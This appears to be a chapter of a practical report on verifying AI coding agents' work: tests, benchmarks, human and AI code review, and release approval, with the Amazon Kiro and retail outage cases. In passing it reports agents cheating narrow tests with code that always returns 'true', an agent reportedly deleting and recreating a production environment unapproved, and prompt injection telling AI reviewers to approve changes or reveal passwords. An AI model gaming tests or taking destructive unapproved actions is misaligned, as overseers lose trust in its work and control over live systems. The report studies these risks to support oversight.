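Independent tests can also be wrong. Some accept faulty code, while others reject good code because, for example, they require the exact wording of an error message. The people who wrote each FrontierCode task looked for both problems. They played a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a deliberately wrong solution past the tests. Then they wrote a valid solution unlike their own to see whether the tests would accept it. A team could check the tests for its payment or login code the same way.

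Trying the product by hand can reveal faults in code that the tests don't cover. For the $110 order, the checkout page might do its own division and show three payments of $36.67, which add up to $110.01. Every test of the installment function would still pass. But a person can try only a handful of orders, and has to try them again after each change.

A release to a small share of users tests combinations that nobody thought to try. The more orders it covers, the more it can reveal. If a fault affects one order in 1,000 and the release covers 100 orders a day, the chance that the fault occurs is only about 10% on the first day and takes about a month to reach 95%. The installment fault is much more common, but the wrong cent is in the last payment, which the customer makes two months after the purchase. A week's trial would miss it unless someone compared the scheduled payments with the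 order total. Any fault that occurs during the trial also affects real customers, so earlier checks should already have caught anything that could do serious harm.

More independence doesn't always make a check stronger. A person who tests only one $100 purchase will learn less than they would from a thorough set of tests written by the agent. Using several kinds of checks helps because they are less likely to miss the same errors.

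### The shortcuts developers take

Developers often check less than this. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that their interviewees used when reviewing an agent's finished work. At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways to cope. The researchers settled on describing them as imperfect but necessary for a good-enough review.

The first is to treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did. One developer looked at the plan and the final result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." This is reasonable for a small, routine task whose result is easy to see, but it would fail in the installment example. There, the agent might have planned to "make the payments add up to the order total", which is the right goal, but the code doesn't achieve it. Comparing the plan with the list of changed files would reveal unplanned work, and testing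 each item in the plan separately would reveal any that the code doesn't achieve.

Others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer had the agent run tests that they had agreed on and show the results, because results are easier to review than code. Another was willing to treat the code as a "complete black box", but only if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the product's designer wanted. It makes sense to rely on tests instead of reading the code if both are true. A team may come close to meeting those conditions when it rewrites an old program and can compare the two versions' output on thousands of real inputs, but few tasks come with such a complete set of expected outputs. Someone can check how much a set of tests would miss by putting a fault into the code on purpose and seeing whether the tests fail.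 For example, the agent's installment test would still pass if the code were changed to overcharge every order under $50 by a cent.

A third habit was skimming. Before sharing code, one developer glanced at the name and inputs of every function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request, to check that the main parts were there and connected properly. Skimming works for obvious faults, such as a missing file, but is much less likely to catch a misplaced `+ 1`. A diagram drawn by the agent may also repeat the agent's misunderstanding. A developer can test the habit by tracing one real order through the code by hand to see whether the skim missed anything.

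Finally, developers trusted agents in areas they didn't know. One said they usually had to trust the model about libraries they had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Such trust is fine for a throwaway prototype, or when the result is easy to check without knowing the language. For anything more serious, an hour with someone who knows the language would show whether the trust was justified.

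One interviewee gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. For example, two agents that start from the complaint about $100 might both add a cent to the last payment.

The interviews show that "I tested it" can describe very different amounts of work, but not how often any of these shortcuts let a fault through.

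### Passing tests and acceptable work

The best direct comparison between passing tests and acceptable work comes from METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to decide whether an agent has solved each of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 agent-written changes to three of these projects. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

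The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this figure, so a 34% approval rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the agents' test-passing changes. Some objections concerned style or the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the change didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

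The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old, so the share may well be different today.

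Tests can also reject correct work. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. METR's maintainers found that the grader had rejected a valid change in only 1 of 27 problems. The results may differ because the problems were selected differently, and with only 27 problems, the true rate could be almost one in five.

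Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a newer benchmark meant to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain. Many criteria cover things the request doesn't mention but a careful programmer would work out. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent should fix both. In the shop, that might mean checking whether refunds have the same rounding error as installments.

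In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A change that fails any essential requirement gets zero, while one that meets them all can still lose points for matters such as readability, so 49.1% isn't the share of Claude Fable 5.2's changes that maintainers would merge. The share that meets every essential requirement is at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

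The standard also appears stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model answer differs from the change the project merged, and its audits often found subtle faults in the original. One audit found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted.

Some failures have no effect that a user could notice. In a task from the first version of the benchmark, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Lu and colleagues failed this solution even though the output was identical. If someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. That is a sensible reason to send the work back if people will maintain the product for years.

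An agent may also do well on a benchmark by finding the answer rather than working it out. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that runs in this intermediate version scored zero if they were flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contained the solution.

Rejections in real projects are harder to interpret than benchmark scores. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents. Only 35.7% showed clear signs that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. A team that counts every rejection as bad code will therefore underestimate its agents.

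A merge can also make an agent's work look better than it was. In 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests, reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own. These revisions commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks or a project's conventions rather than the main function of the code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests were merged less often and took longer to review than their other ones.

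### How often merged changes need fixing

A merged change can still be wrong, and one way to tell is to look for later repairs. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such repairs in popular open-source projects. They compared merged pull requests from five coding agents, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code, with people's merged pull requests, all from the first half of 2025.

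The researchers first searched for pull requests labeled as fixes that the project had merged within 30 days of the earlier change and that edited at least one of the same files. Most of these were unrelated to any mistake in the earlier change, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each pair and decide whether the later change repaired a fault that the earlier one had introduced. One researcher checked 30 of its positive verdicts for agents and 30 for people, and agreed with 27 in each sample.

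| Author of the merged change | Merged changes | Needed a fix within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 2,012 | 74 | 3.7% |
| Person | 4,063 | 95 | 2.3% |

That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes. The researchers also compared agents and people within the same projects, because agents might have worked more in projects where everyone's code needs a lot of fixing. In this comparison, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

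Worse code may not fully explain this. Nobody assigned tasks at random, so agents and people may have worked on different kinds of problem. Agents also make repairs easy. The same agent that wrote the original change opened about 70% of the fixes to agents' work, and a maintainer who can request a repair in one sentence may fix small faults that they would have tolerated in a person's code. The agents in the study are also more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes or take on harder work.

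In the study, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so watching a new change is most useful then. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits (saved steps) as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of files. Supervisors therefore have a reason to run another independent test when an agent needed many attempts to get a change accepted.

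Both percentages are minimums, because the count leaves out slower repairs, repairs in other files and faults that nobody has noticed. The count could easily have missed the installment error, since no customer would pay the wrong last installment until two months after the purchase.

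## Reading and reviewing the agent's code

The agent's installment repair passed its own test, but a colleague reading it might have asked why the last payment always gets exactly one extra cent. Besides finding faults like this, code review spreads knowledge of the code, keeps colleagues aware of changes, and makes more than one person responsible for the result.

Code review is widely used, but the evidence that it finds faults is mixed. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments were about style, small improvements and questions about intent. It also cites a paper that concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors of logic. Review takes up 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organizations. Other studies have linked sparse review to more faults after release, although teams that review more may also be more careful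 in other ways.

A reviewer can also contribute knowledge that isn't in the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments by people on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code elsewhere in the project. In one case, an agent had documented one way of running an evaluation, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed many such references. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the need for this knowledge isn't unique to agents' code.

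### Why agents' code is harder to review

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how reviewers are coping. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, and then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. The paper doesn't name the company, but all four researchers worked at Microsoft at the time.

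The survey ran from 29 July to 21 August 2026. Of the 28,130 people invited, 2,590 gave usable answers, a response rate of 9%. Only those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring began could compare the two periods, and most comparison questions went to random subsets of them. Nearly every question in this table therefore has answers from between 242 and 322 people. The remaining respondents gave neutral answers.

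| Since AI-assisted authoring began | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Keeping up with reviews has become harder | 56% | 22% |
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
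| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

With about 300 answers per question, chance alone could move these figures by five or six percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger concern, because developers who are fed up with reviewing may have been especially keen to answer, or too busy to do so.

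The problem gets worse when changes are both numerous and large, because a reviewer has more of them to get through and each takes longer to understand. Faults are also easier to miss in a large change. One interviewee described an agent's fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realized this only after merging it.

Authors who wrote code by hand can usually explain why a line is there, but those who delegated it to an agent sometimes can't. One interviewee had heard the answer "AI just did this and I left it like that". The reviewer then has to work out the purpose from the code, and may not be able to tell a deliberate choice from an accident. Reviewers also used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely, but that colleague's record is a poor guide to code an agent wrote. One reviewer now checks every change as closely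 as an intern's.

Revisions add to the reviewer's work because an agent asked to correct one line may also rewrite the code around it, and the reviewer then has to read the whole change again. When a person makes the correction, the reviewer can usually check just that line. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on agents' code than on people's. One of Newman's interviewees ended up coaching the agent through the change's author, who just passed the comments along.

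Descriptions of changes lack context less often than before, probably because agents write them readily, although interviewees complained that the descriptions often leave out why the author wanted the change. Survey respondents also reported fewer revisions that ignored their comments. Interviewees reported more, perhaps because they review more than most and some work on old code that agents handle badly.

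The shift toward design and intent could be good or bad, depending on its cause. If an AI reviewer has already dealt with typing errors and missing checks, a person can focus on whether the feature makes sense. But a reviewer who has no time to read the code line by line will also end up discussing the design. Newman and colleagues found both causes in their interviews. The share who more often review less thoroughly than they want, 47%, suggests that lack of time explains a good part of the shift.

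### Better reviews, but no easier to keep up

Of all respondents at the company, 82% had already used AI to review code, mostly to understand a change or to discuss and draft comments. Asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. Yet those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't.

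These results are compatible because AI can make each review faster, and perhaps better, while total review time still rises if there are enough extra changes to review. Suppose a developer used to review ten changes a week at 30 minutes each, five hours in total. AI cuts each review to 20 minutes, but agents now produce twenty changes a week, so reviewing takes six hours and 40 minutes.

The developers with the most code to review also have the most reason to try AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Comparing that person with a colleague who has few reviews and no need for AI would make AI look useless, even if it had saved the interviewee hours. The survey also included few non-users for comparison.

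Newman and colleagues also asked different people about quality and about keeping up, splitting the survey into two branches to keep it short. So the results don't show that the same people felt their reviews had become both better and less thorough. Someone could reasonably feel both, though. An AI reviewer might point out a missing check that the person would have overlooked, while the person never considers whether refunds still work. Of those asked about AI review, 46% worried at least half the time that relying on it had left their own review insufficient.

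The survey suggests that a company can't expect to solve its review backlog just by turning on AI review, but it doesn't show that AI review fails to save time.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Respondents' most frequent complaint about AI review was that it missed important problems, which 54% said happened at least half the time. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this directly by giving three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. The researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and their own reading. The AI reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests, and each model reviewed every change at three effort settings.

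| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | $0.01 |

For a few cents, the best reviewer caught more than half of the faults that the tests missed and raised few false alarms. But its approval is weak evidence that a change is correct. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six of the test-passing Django changes in their source data is wrong. If a team let Opus at high effort decide which changes to merge, about one in eleven of the merged changes would still be wrong. About two-thirds of its rejections would be right, which is enough to justify a look at them.

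Low-effort review isn't worth the savings. At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 changes without any step-by-step reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Medium effort caught 11 more wrong changes than low effort for about five cents more per review, while high effort caught only one more than medium.

These miss rates may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes, the original bug report may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked, so some of the approvals could have been right. The changes had also already passed one set of tests, so the easiest faults were gone. On the other hand, Django is public, and Opus could reproduce much of the official solution to many of these problems from memory, which it couldn't do for a company's private code. The study also didn't have people review the same 90 changes, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

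Repeating a review may not help much. When the researchers had Opus review a change again, it gave the same verdict all 20 times. In Newman's survey, respondents who had used several passes or several agents rated this among the most useful ways to improve AI review, but interviewees noticed that the extra passes sometimes found the same problems. It makes sense to give each pass a different job, such as checking security or edge cases, and to use a different model for at least one of them. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, 94% of the AI reviews of agents' code came from the agent that had written it.

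AI reviewers also comment on a narrower range of topics than people do. More than 95% of their comments concerned faults or improvements to the code, while people also asked what the author intended, discussed testing and explained how the project worked. Projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. Some of that gap may be due to comments nobody read, since over 85% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. The data stop in November 2025, so they don't cover current models.

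AI reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because a pull request can contain hidden instructions to approve the change or reveal passwords. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, therefore advises teams to isolate review agents and give them as little access as possible.

### A procedure for reviewing agents' changes

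Newman and colleagues asked which two strategies, apart from AI review, had helped reviewers most. The most common choice was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%) and documenting unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%). Fifteen percent chose requiring a change to be ready before anyone asks for review. People could choose only strategies they had used or seen. Only 41% could choose the top strategy, and about two-thirds of them did. These figures reflect opinions, and the researchers didn't test whether any strategy catches more faults.

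Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found similar expectations. Most wouldn't reject a change just because an agent wrote it, but they wanted limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, an author who responds, and someone to maintain the code later. If any of these is missing, the reviewer has to supply it.

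The following procedure puts these preferences in order and adds OWASP's advice on what to read closely. It suits serious changes, such as changes to payments or login, and teams can shorten it for work that is easy to reverse.

1. The author goes first. They read every changed line, get the build and tests to pass, and make sure they can explain each part without asking the agent. Then they write a few sentences on what the change should do, why they chose this approach, what they checked themselves and who will repair it if it breaks.

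2. The change has one purpose and is small enough to read in one sitting. Neither survey gives a maximum number of lines. A sensible limit is what someone who knows the code can read carefully in an hour. If an agent has renamed a function in 200 files and also changed how it works, the renaming belongs in a separate pull request.

3. AI review comes before human review. One pass compares the change with the requirement, another looks for security flaws, and another lists edits that nobody asked for. The author fixes or answers every comment, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work out which ones are valid.

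4. The reviewer starts with the author's explanation and decides whether the change should exist at all. Next comes the list of changed files, because agents often edit files unrelated to the request, and OWASP considers missed edits of this kind the most common failure in reviewing agents' work. Then come the tests, to see whether the agent has deleted any or made them easier to pass. After that, the reviewer reads the code that could do the most harm, including scripts that run automatically during a build or release, and then the rest.

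5. After each revision, the reviewer looks at everything that has changed since the last round. AI can check whether the author has dealt with earlier comments, which 34% of the respondents asked about AI use already have it do. If the agent has rewritten code beyond what the comments called for, the reviewer returns to step 4.

6. The reviewer refuses to start if the build fails, the change is too large, the author can't explain it, there is no convincing evidence of testing, or nobody will be responsible for it afterward. If the reviewer doesn't know that part of the code, they pass the change to someone who does.

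In step 4, the riskiest code is worth reading before the AI reviewer's comments. Newman and colleagues cite research suggesting that pointing reviewers to particular places can make them worse at finding faults on their own.

For the installment repair, step 1 would have required the author to write that the payments must add up to the order total. A reviewer who had read that sentence could try $90 in their head and see that the extra cent is wrong. Without that sentence, the code looks like a reasonable fix for the reported missing cent.

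The procedure moves work back to authors, who may resist it if their employer counts only how much they produce. One interviewee said that, in performance reviews, employers might value targets such as merging three pull requests a week. A reviewer who refuses an oversized change needs a manager who will accept the delay. Newman and colleagues recommend that companies make time for review and recognize it when they assess performance.

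### Does anyone have to read the code?

All of this assumes that a person should read the code, which some developers now dispute. OWASP tells teams not to "Deploy AI-generated code that no human has reviewed and approved". It also rejects AI approval as a substitute. Every change needs a human owner who understands it and answers for its security.

Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux operating system, took a similar but softer position by vote in August 2026. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, but contributors are expected to "understand, review, test" and where necessary modify their output. It beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. A proposal to ban AI-written contributions failed. Its supporters raised a concern that also appears in Newman's interviews, that newcomers who submit AI output they don't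 understand will exhaust the volunteers who review it.

Debian's resolution makes the contributor responsible for reviewing AI output, and OWASP asks for approval by a responsible developer, who could be the person who ran the agent. Neither clearly requires a second person to read the code, so a developer working alone could satisfy both by carefully reading their own agent's work.

StrongDM, a security software company, has the opposite rule. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its co-founder and technology chief, McCarthy (2026), lists "Code must not be reviewed by humans" among the rules of the company's AI team. Willison (2026), who had already seen a demonstration of the team's work, described it as a level of AI use where nobody even looks at the code. According to StrongDM, people concentrate on specifying what the software should do and on correcting the system that produces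 it.

The team replaced review with a demanding form of testing. It found early on that agents would cheat on narrow tests, for instance with code that always returns "true". So it wrote scenarios that describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase so that the agent couldn't rewrite them to match its code. An AI model judges what share of the scenario runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

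The best argument for dropping mandatory review is that review gives a false sense of safety. Monperrus argues that people reading an agent's long and plausible code can't find its subtle errors, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people read more hurriedly. A company would then be better off using those hours to write precise requirements and set up independent checks. But Monperrus doesn't go as far as StrongDM. He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally required, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully solved prompt injection.

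The best argument for reading the code is that tests and scenarios cover only what someone thought to specify. Suppose an agent fixes the export button but also adds a line that copies customers' addresses into a log that every employee can open. The button works and every scenario passes. Someone reading the change could notice the extra line without having predicted it. An AI reviewer might notice it too, unless it tends to miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

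Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that rules like StrongDM's upend how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. This is a good argument for giving every change a named owner, but a weaker one for having that owner read every line, since managers are routinely responsible for work they haven't inspected. It matters more that the owner has some reliable way of knowing that the code is safe.

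The evidence on human reviewers partly supports Monperrus. Many of the developers in Newman's survey reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". His claim that agents can already take over is harder to defend. He relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested were much newer than the agents in METR's study, but still accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes.

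Results from one company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI are more encouraging for people who favor less review. Newman and colleagues say AI review largely replaced human review there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers at the company followed an AI-labeled pull request with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than they did other pull requests. They also opened new-feature pull requests 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the earlier change, and they call the result suggestive. They also compared AI-labeled code with other code at the same company, so the results can't show what would have happened if people had read more of either.

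McCarthy gives no figures on how many faults reached customers, so StrongDM's account doesn't settle the matter. The scenarios are a good idea whether or not anyone reads the code, and other teams could adopt them without the ban.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory of the dispute. It proposes that whether agents make software better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how the team organizes review. This hypothesis is based on what practitioners believe, but it fits the evidence better than a rule that agents always improve software or always make it worse.

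A team can reasonably skip reading a change that is easy to reverse and has good independent tests. If the change affects payments, login or personal data, someone who knows the code should read all of it carefully, because AI reviewers still miss too much to be the only readers. None of these studies compares careful human reading with spending the same hours on better scenarios. A company could test this by randomly assigning similar changes to one or the other and counting the faults that reach customers.

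## Approving changes to live systems

Unless a company deploys automatically after each merge, someone has to decide when a reviewed change reaches customers. That decision depends partly on things that aren't in the code, such as whether anyone will be available that night if the checkout page fails.

### Who approves a release, and what they need to see

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for customers (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle), recommends letting an agent do everything until it reaches the production gate, where it stops. The agent deploys freely to development systems. For production, it prepares the release, and a named release manager authorizes it. The rules for staging fall between these two.

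Naming one person to approve a change helps because members of a group can each assume someone else has checked it. That person should know the system, have the authority to refuse the change, and not be its author.

The gate also has to stop an agent that tries to get past it without approval. The playbook includes a sample script that blocks any command containing both "deploy" and "production" unless a release approval is on file. Like any list of forbidden commands, the script is easy to get around, and it accepts any text as an approval, including an old one. A team that copies it should therefore follow Anthropic's advice to give agents no production credentials by default. Yubico, which makes physical security keys, sells a stricter gate that requires a person to sign each approval with their key. The signature proves who approved which action, but not that they understood it.

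To make a real decision, the approver of the installment repair from the earlier example would need answers to these questions:

| Question | Answer for the installment repair |
|---|---|
| What will change for users? | Installments will add up to the order total |
| Which checks ran on this exact version? | Results from the build system and the reviewer's name, not the agent's summary |
| Who gets it first? | 1% of customers who pay in installments |
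| What would stop the release? | Any order whose installments don't match its total |
| How would the team withdraw it? | One command, which someone tried in staging last week |
| What would withdrawal not repair? | Payment schedules the faulty version had already created |

"This exact version" matters because an agent may have made another small edit after the tests ran. If nobody can answer the last three questions, the approver has good reason to refuse the change, even if the code looks perfect.

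### Releasing gradually and withdrawing a change

In a gradual release, the old and new versions run side by side. The new one might go to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone, with a waiting period and a stop condition at each step. The approver can authorize the whole sequence in advance or only the next step.

In the playbook, Anthropic suggests watching for the stop condition with a simple script that uses no AI model. The script tracks a figure such as the rate of server errors and responds according to how many standard deviations (a measure of normal variation) the figure is from its usual average. At one, the script logs the deviation. At two, it calls Claude to diagnose the problem without changing anything. At three, Claude may propose a fix or start a procedure that people approved beforehand, such as rolling back the latest deployment.

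A script like this can miss a bad release if it looks only at the total number of failures. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 requests normally fail, with a standard deviation of 4, so a rollback starts at 32 failures. A new version goes to 1% of users and fails one request in ten. It handles 100 of the 10,000 requests and adds about 10 failures, bringing the total to about 30. Claude would start a diagnosis, but no rollback would start, even though the new version fails 50 times as often as the old one. Ten failures in 100 requests would be obvious if the team measured the new version separately.

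Error rates also can't reveal a wrong charge like the extra cent in the faulty installment repair. The author and approver should therefore agree before the release on a stop condition that fits the change.

Anthropic requires a person to authorize a release but lets an agent roll one back. This makes sense because returning to a version that worked yesterday is usually safer than continuing with a failing one. The company wants rollback to be a single command and the procedure a team rehearses most.

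A rollback can fail if the new version has changed something the old one relies on. If an agent renames the database column that holds prices, the old version will look for a column that no longer exists. It is safer to add the new column, keep both up to date for a few weeks, and delete the old one in a separate release. That deletion needs its own approval because it is hard to reverse.

### How Amazon's Kiro interrupted a cloud service

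Four people told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

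Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

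These accounts conflict less than they seem to, and mainly about the cause. Amazon's statement neither mentions nor denies the deletion, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. Amazon has a point that the wrong permissions would have been dangerous whoever held them, but permissions determine only what can happen. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete the environment, and nobody had to approve that choice before it took effect.

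The number of incidents is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported a second one involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but this denial covered only AWS. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The company doesn't say whether a colleague now approves each change or only the access. Approving only the access wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from deleting something later.

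### The disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. NDTV describes two of them, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the causes. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. It followed a production change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

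On 10 March, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. It attributed this to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's stores. Ars Technica reprinted the article as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a headline that presents the rule as new. In the copy that the Nexa Center reposted, engineers "require" the sign-off, wording that could also describe an existing rule.

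Amazon denies both versions. In a statement, it says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

| Question | Reported from internal documents | Amazon's reply | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
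| Did AI contribute to the outages? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor in a trend since the third quarter of 2025 | Only one recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code | What role AI played in the earlier incidents |
| Do junior engineers need senior sign-off? | Yes, for AI-assisted changes | No | Whether Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted |
| Did critical systems get stricter approval? | Yes, two reviewers per change for 90 days | No new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools | Whether Amazon carried out the plan as described |

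Amazon's statement and the briefing note may both be accurate about AI's role, because they cover different periods. The statement concerns a few outages within one week, while the note described a pattern going back months. But the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026) gives this account, along with Amazon's denials, in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

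In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", even though the engineer was following the tool's advice. It adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

Amazon's denial, read literally, is compatible with the stricter approval for critical systems. According to the documents, a 90-day "code safety reset" covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review each change, and they also had to record it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. These rules depended on how important the system was, regardless of whether AI had helped with the change.

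That is probably the better criterion. If agents write most of a company's code, a rule for AI-assisted changes covers nearly every change but still misses a dangerous one that someone wrote by hand. It also gives engineers a reason not to say they used an agent.

More rules won't help if people can skip them, though. According to an extract in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, some of Amazon's failures happened where a requirement for two people to authorize a change was "either lacking or bypassed". The 5 March change appears to have skipped an existing process. A deployment system that blocks any change without a recorded approval would have stopped it, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

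### How much senior time sign-off takes

Suppose a company requires senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Its 40 engineers each make three such changes a day, and each change takes one of eight seniors 15 minutes to review. That is 120 changes and 30 hours of review a day, or 3.75 hours for each senior. If agents then help the engineers double their output, each senior spends 7.5 hours a day on approvals, which leaves almost no time for other work.

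Limiting sign-off to the riskiest tenth of changes frees most of that time, and the company can use some of it for more careful reviews:

| | Every change, 15 minutes each | Riskiest tenth, 15 minutes each | Riskiest tenth, an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to approve per day | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Total senior time per day | 30 hours | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Time per senior per day | 3.75 hours | 22.5 minutes | 1.5 hours |
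| Time per senior if output doubles | 7.5 hours | 45 minutes | 3 hours |
| Share of serious faults caught | 20% | 14% | 42% |

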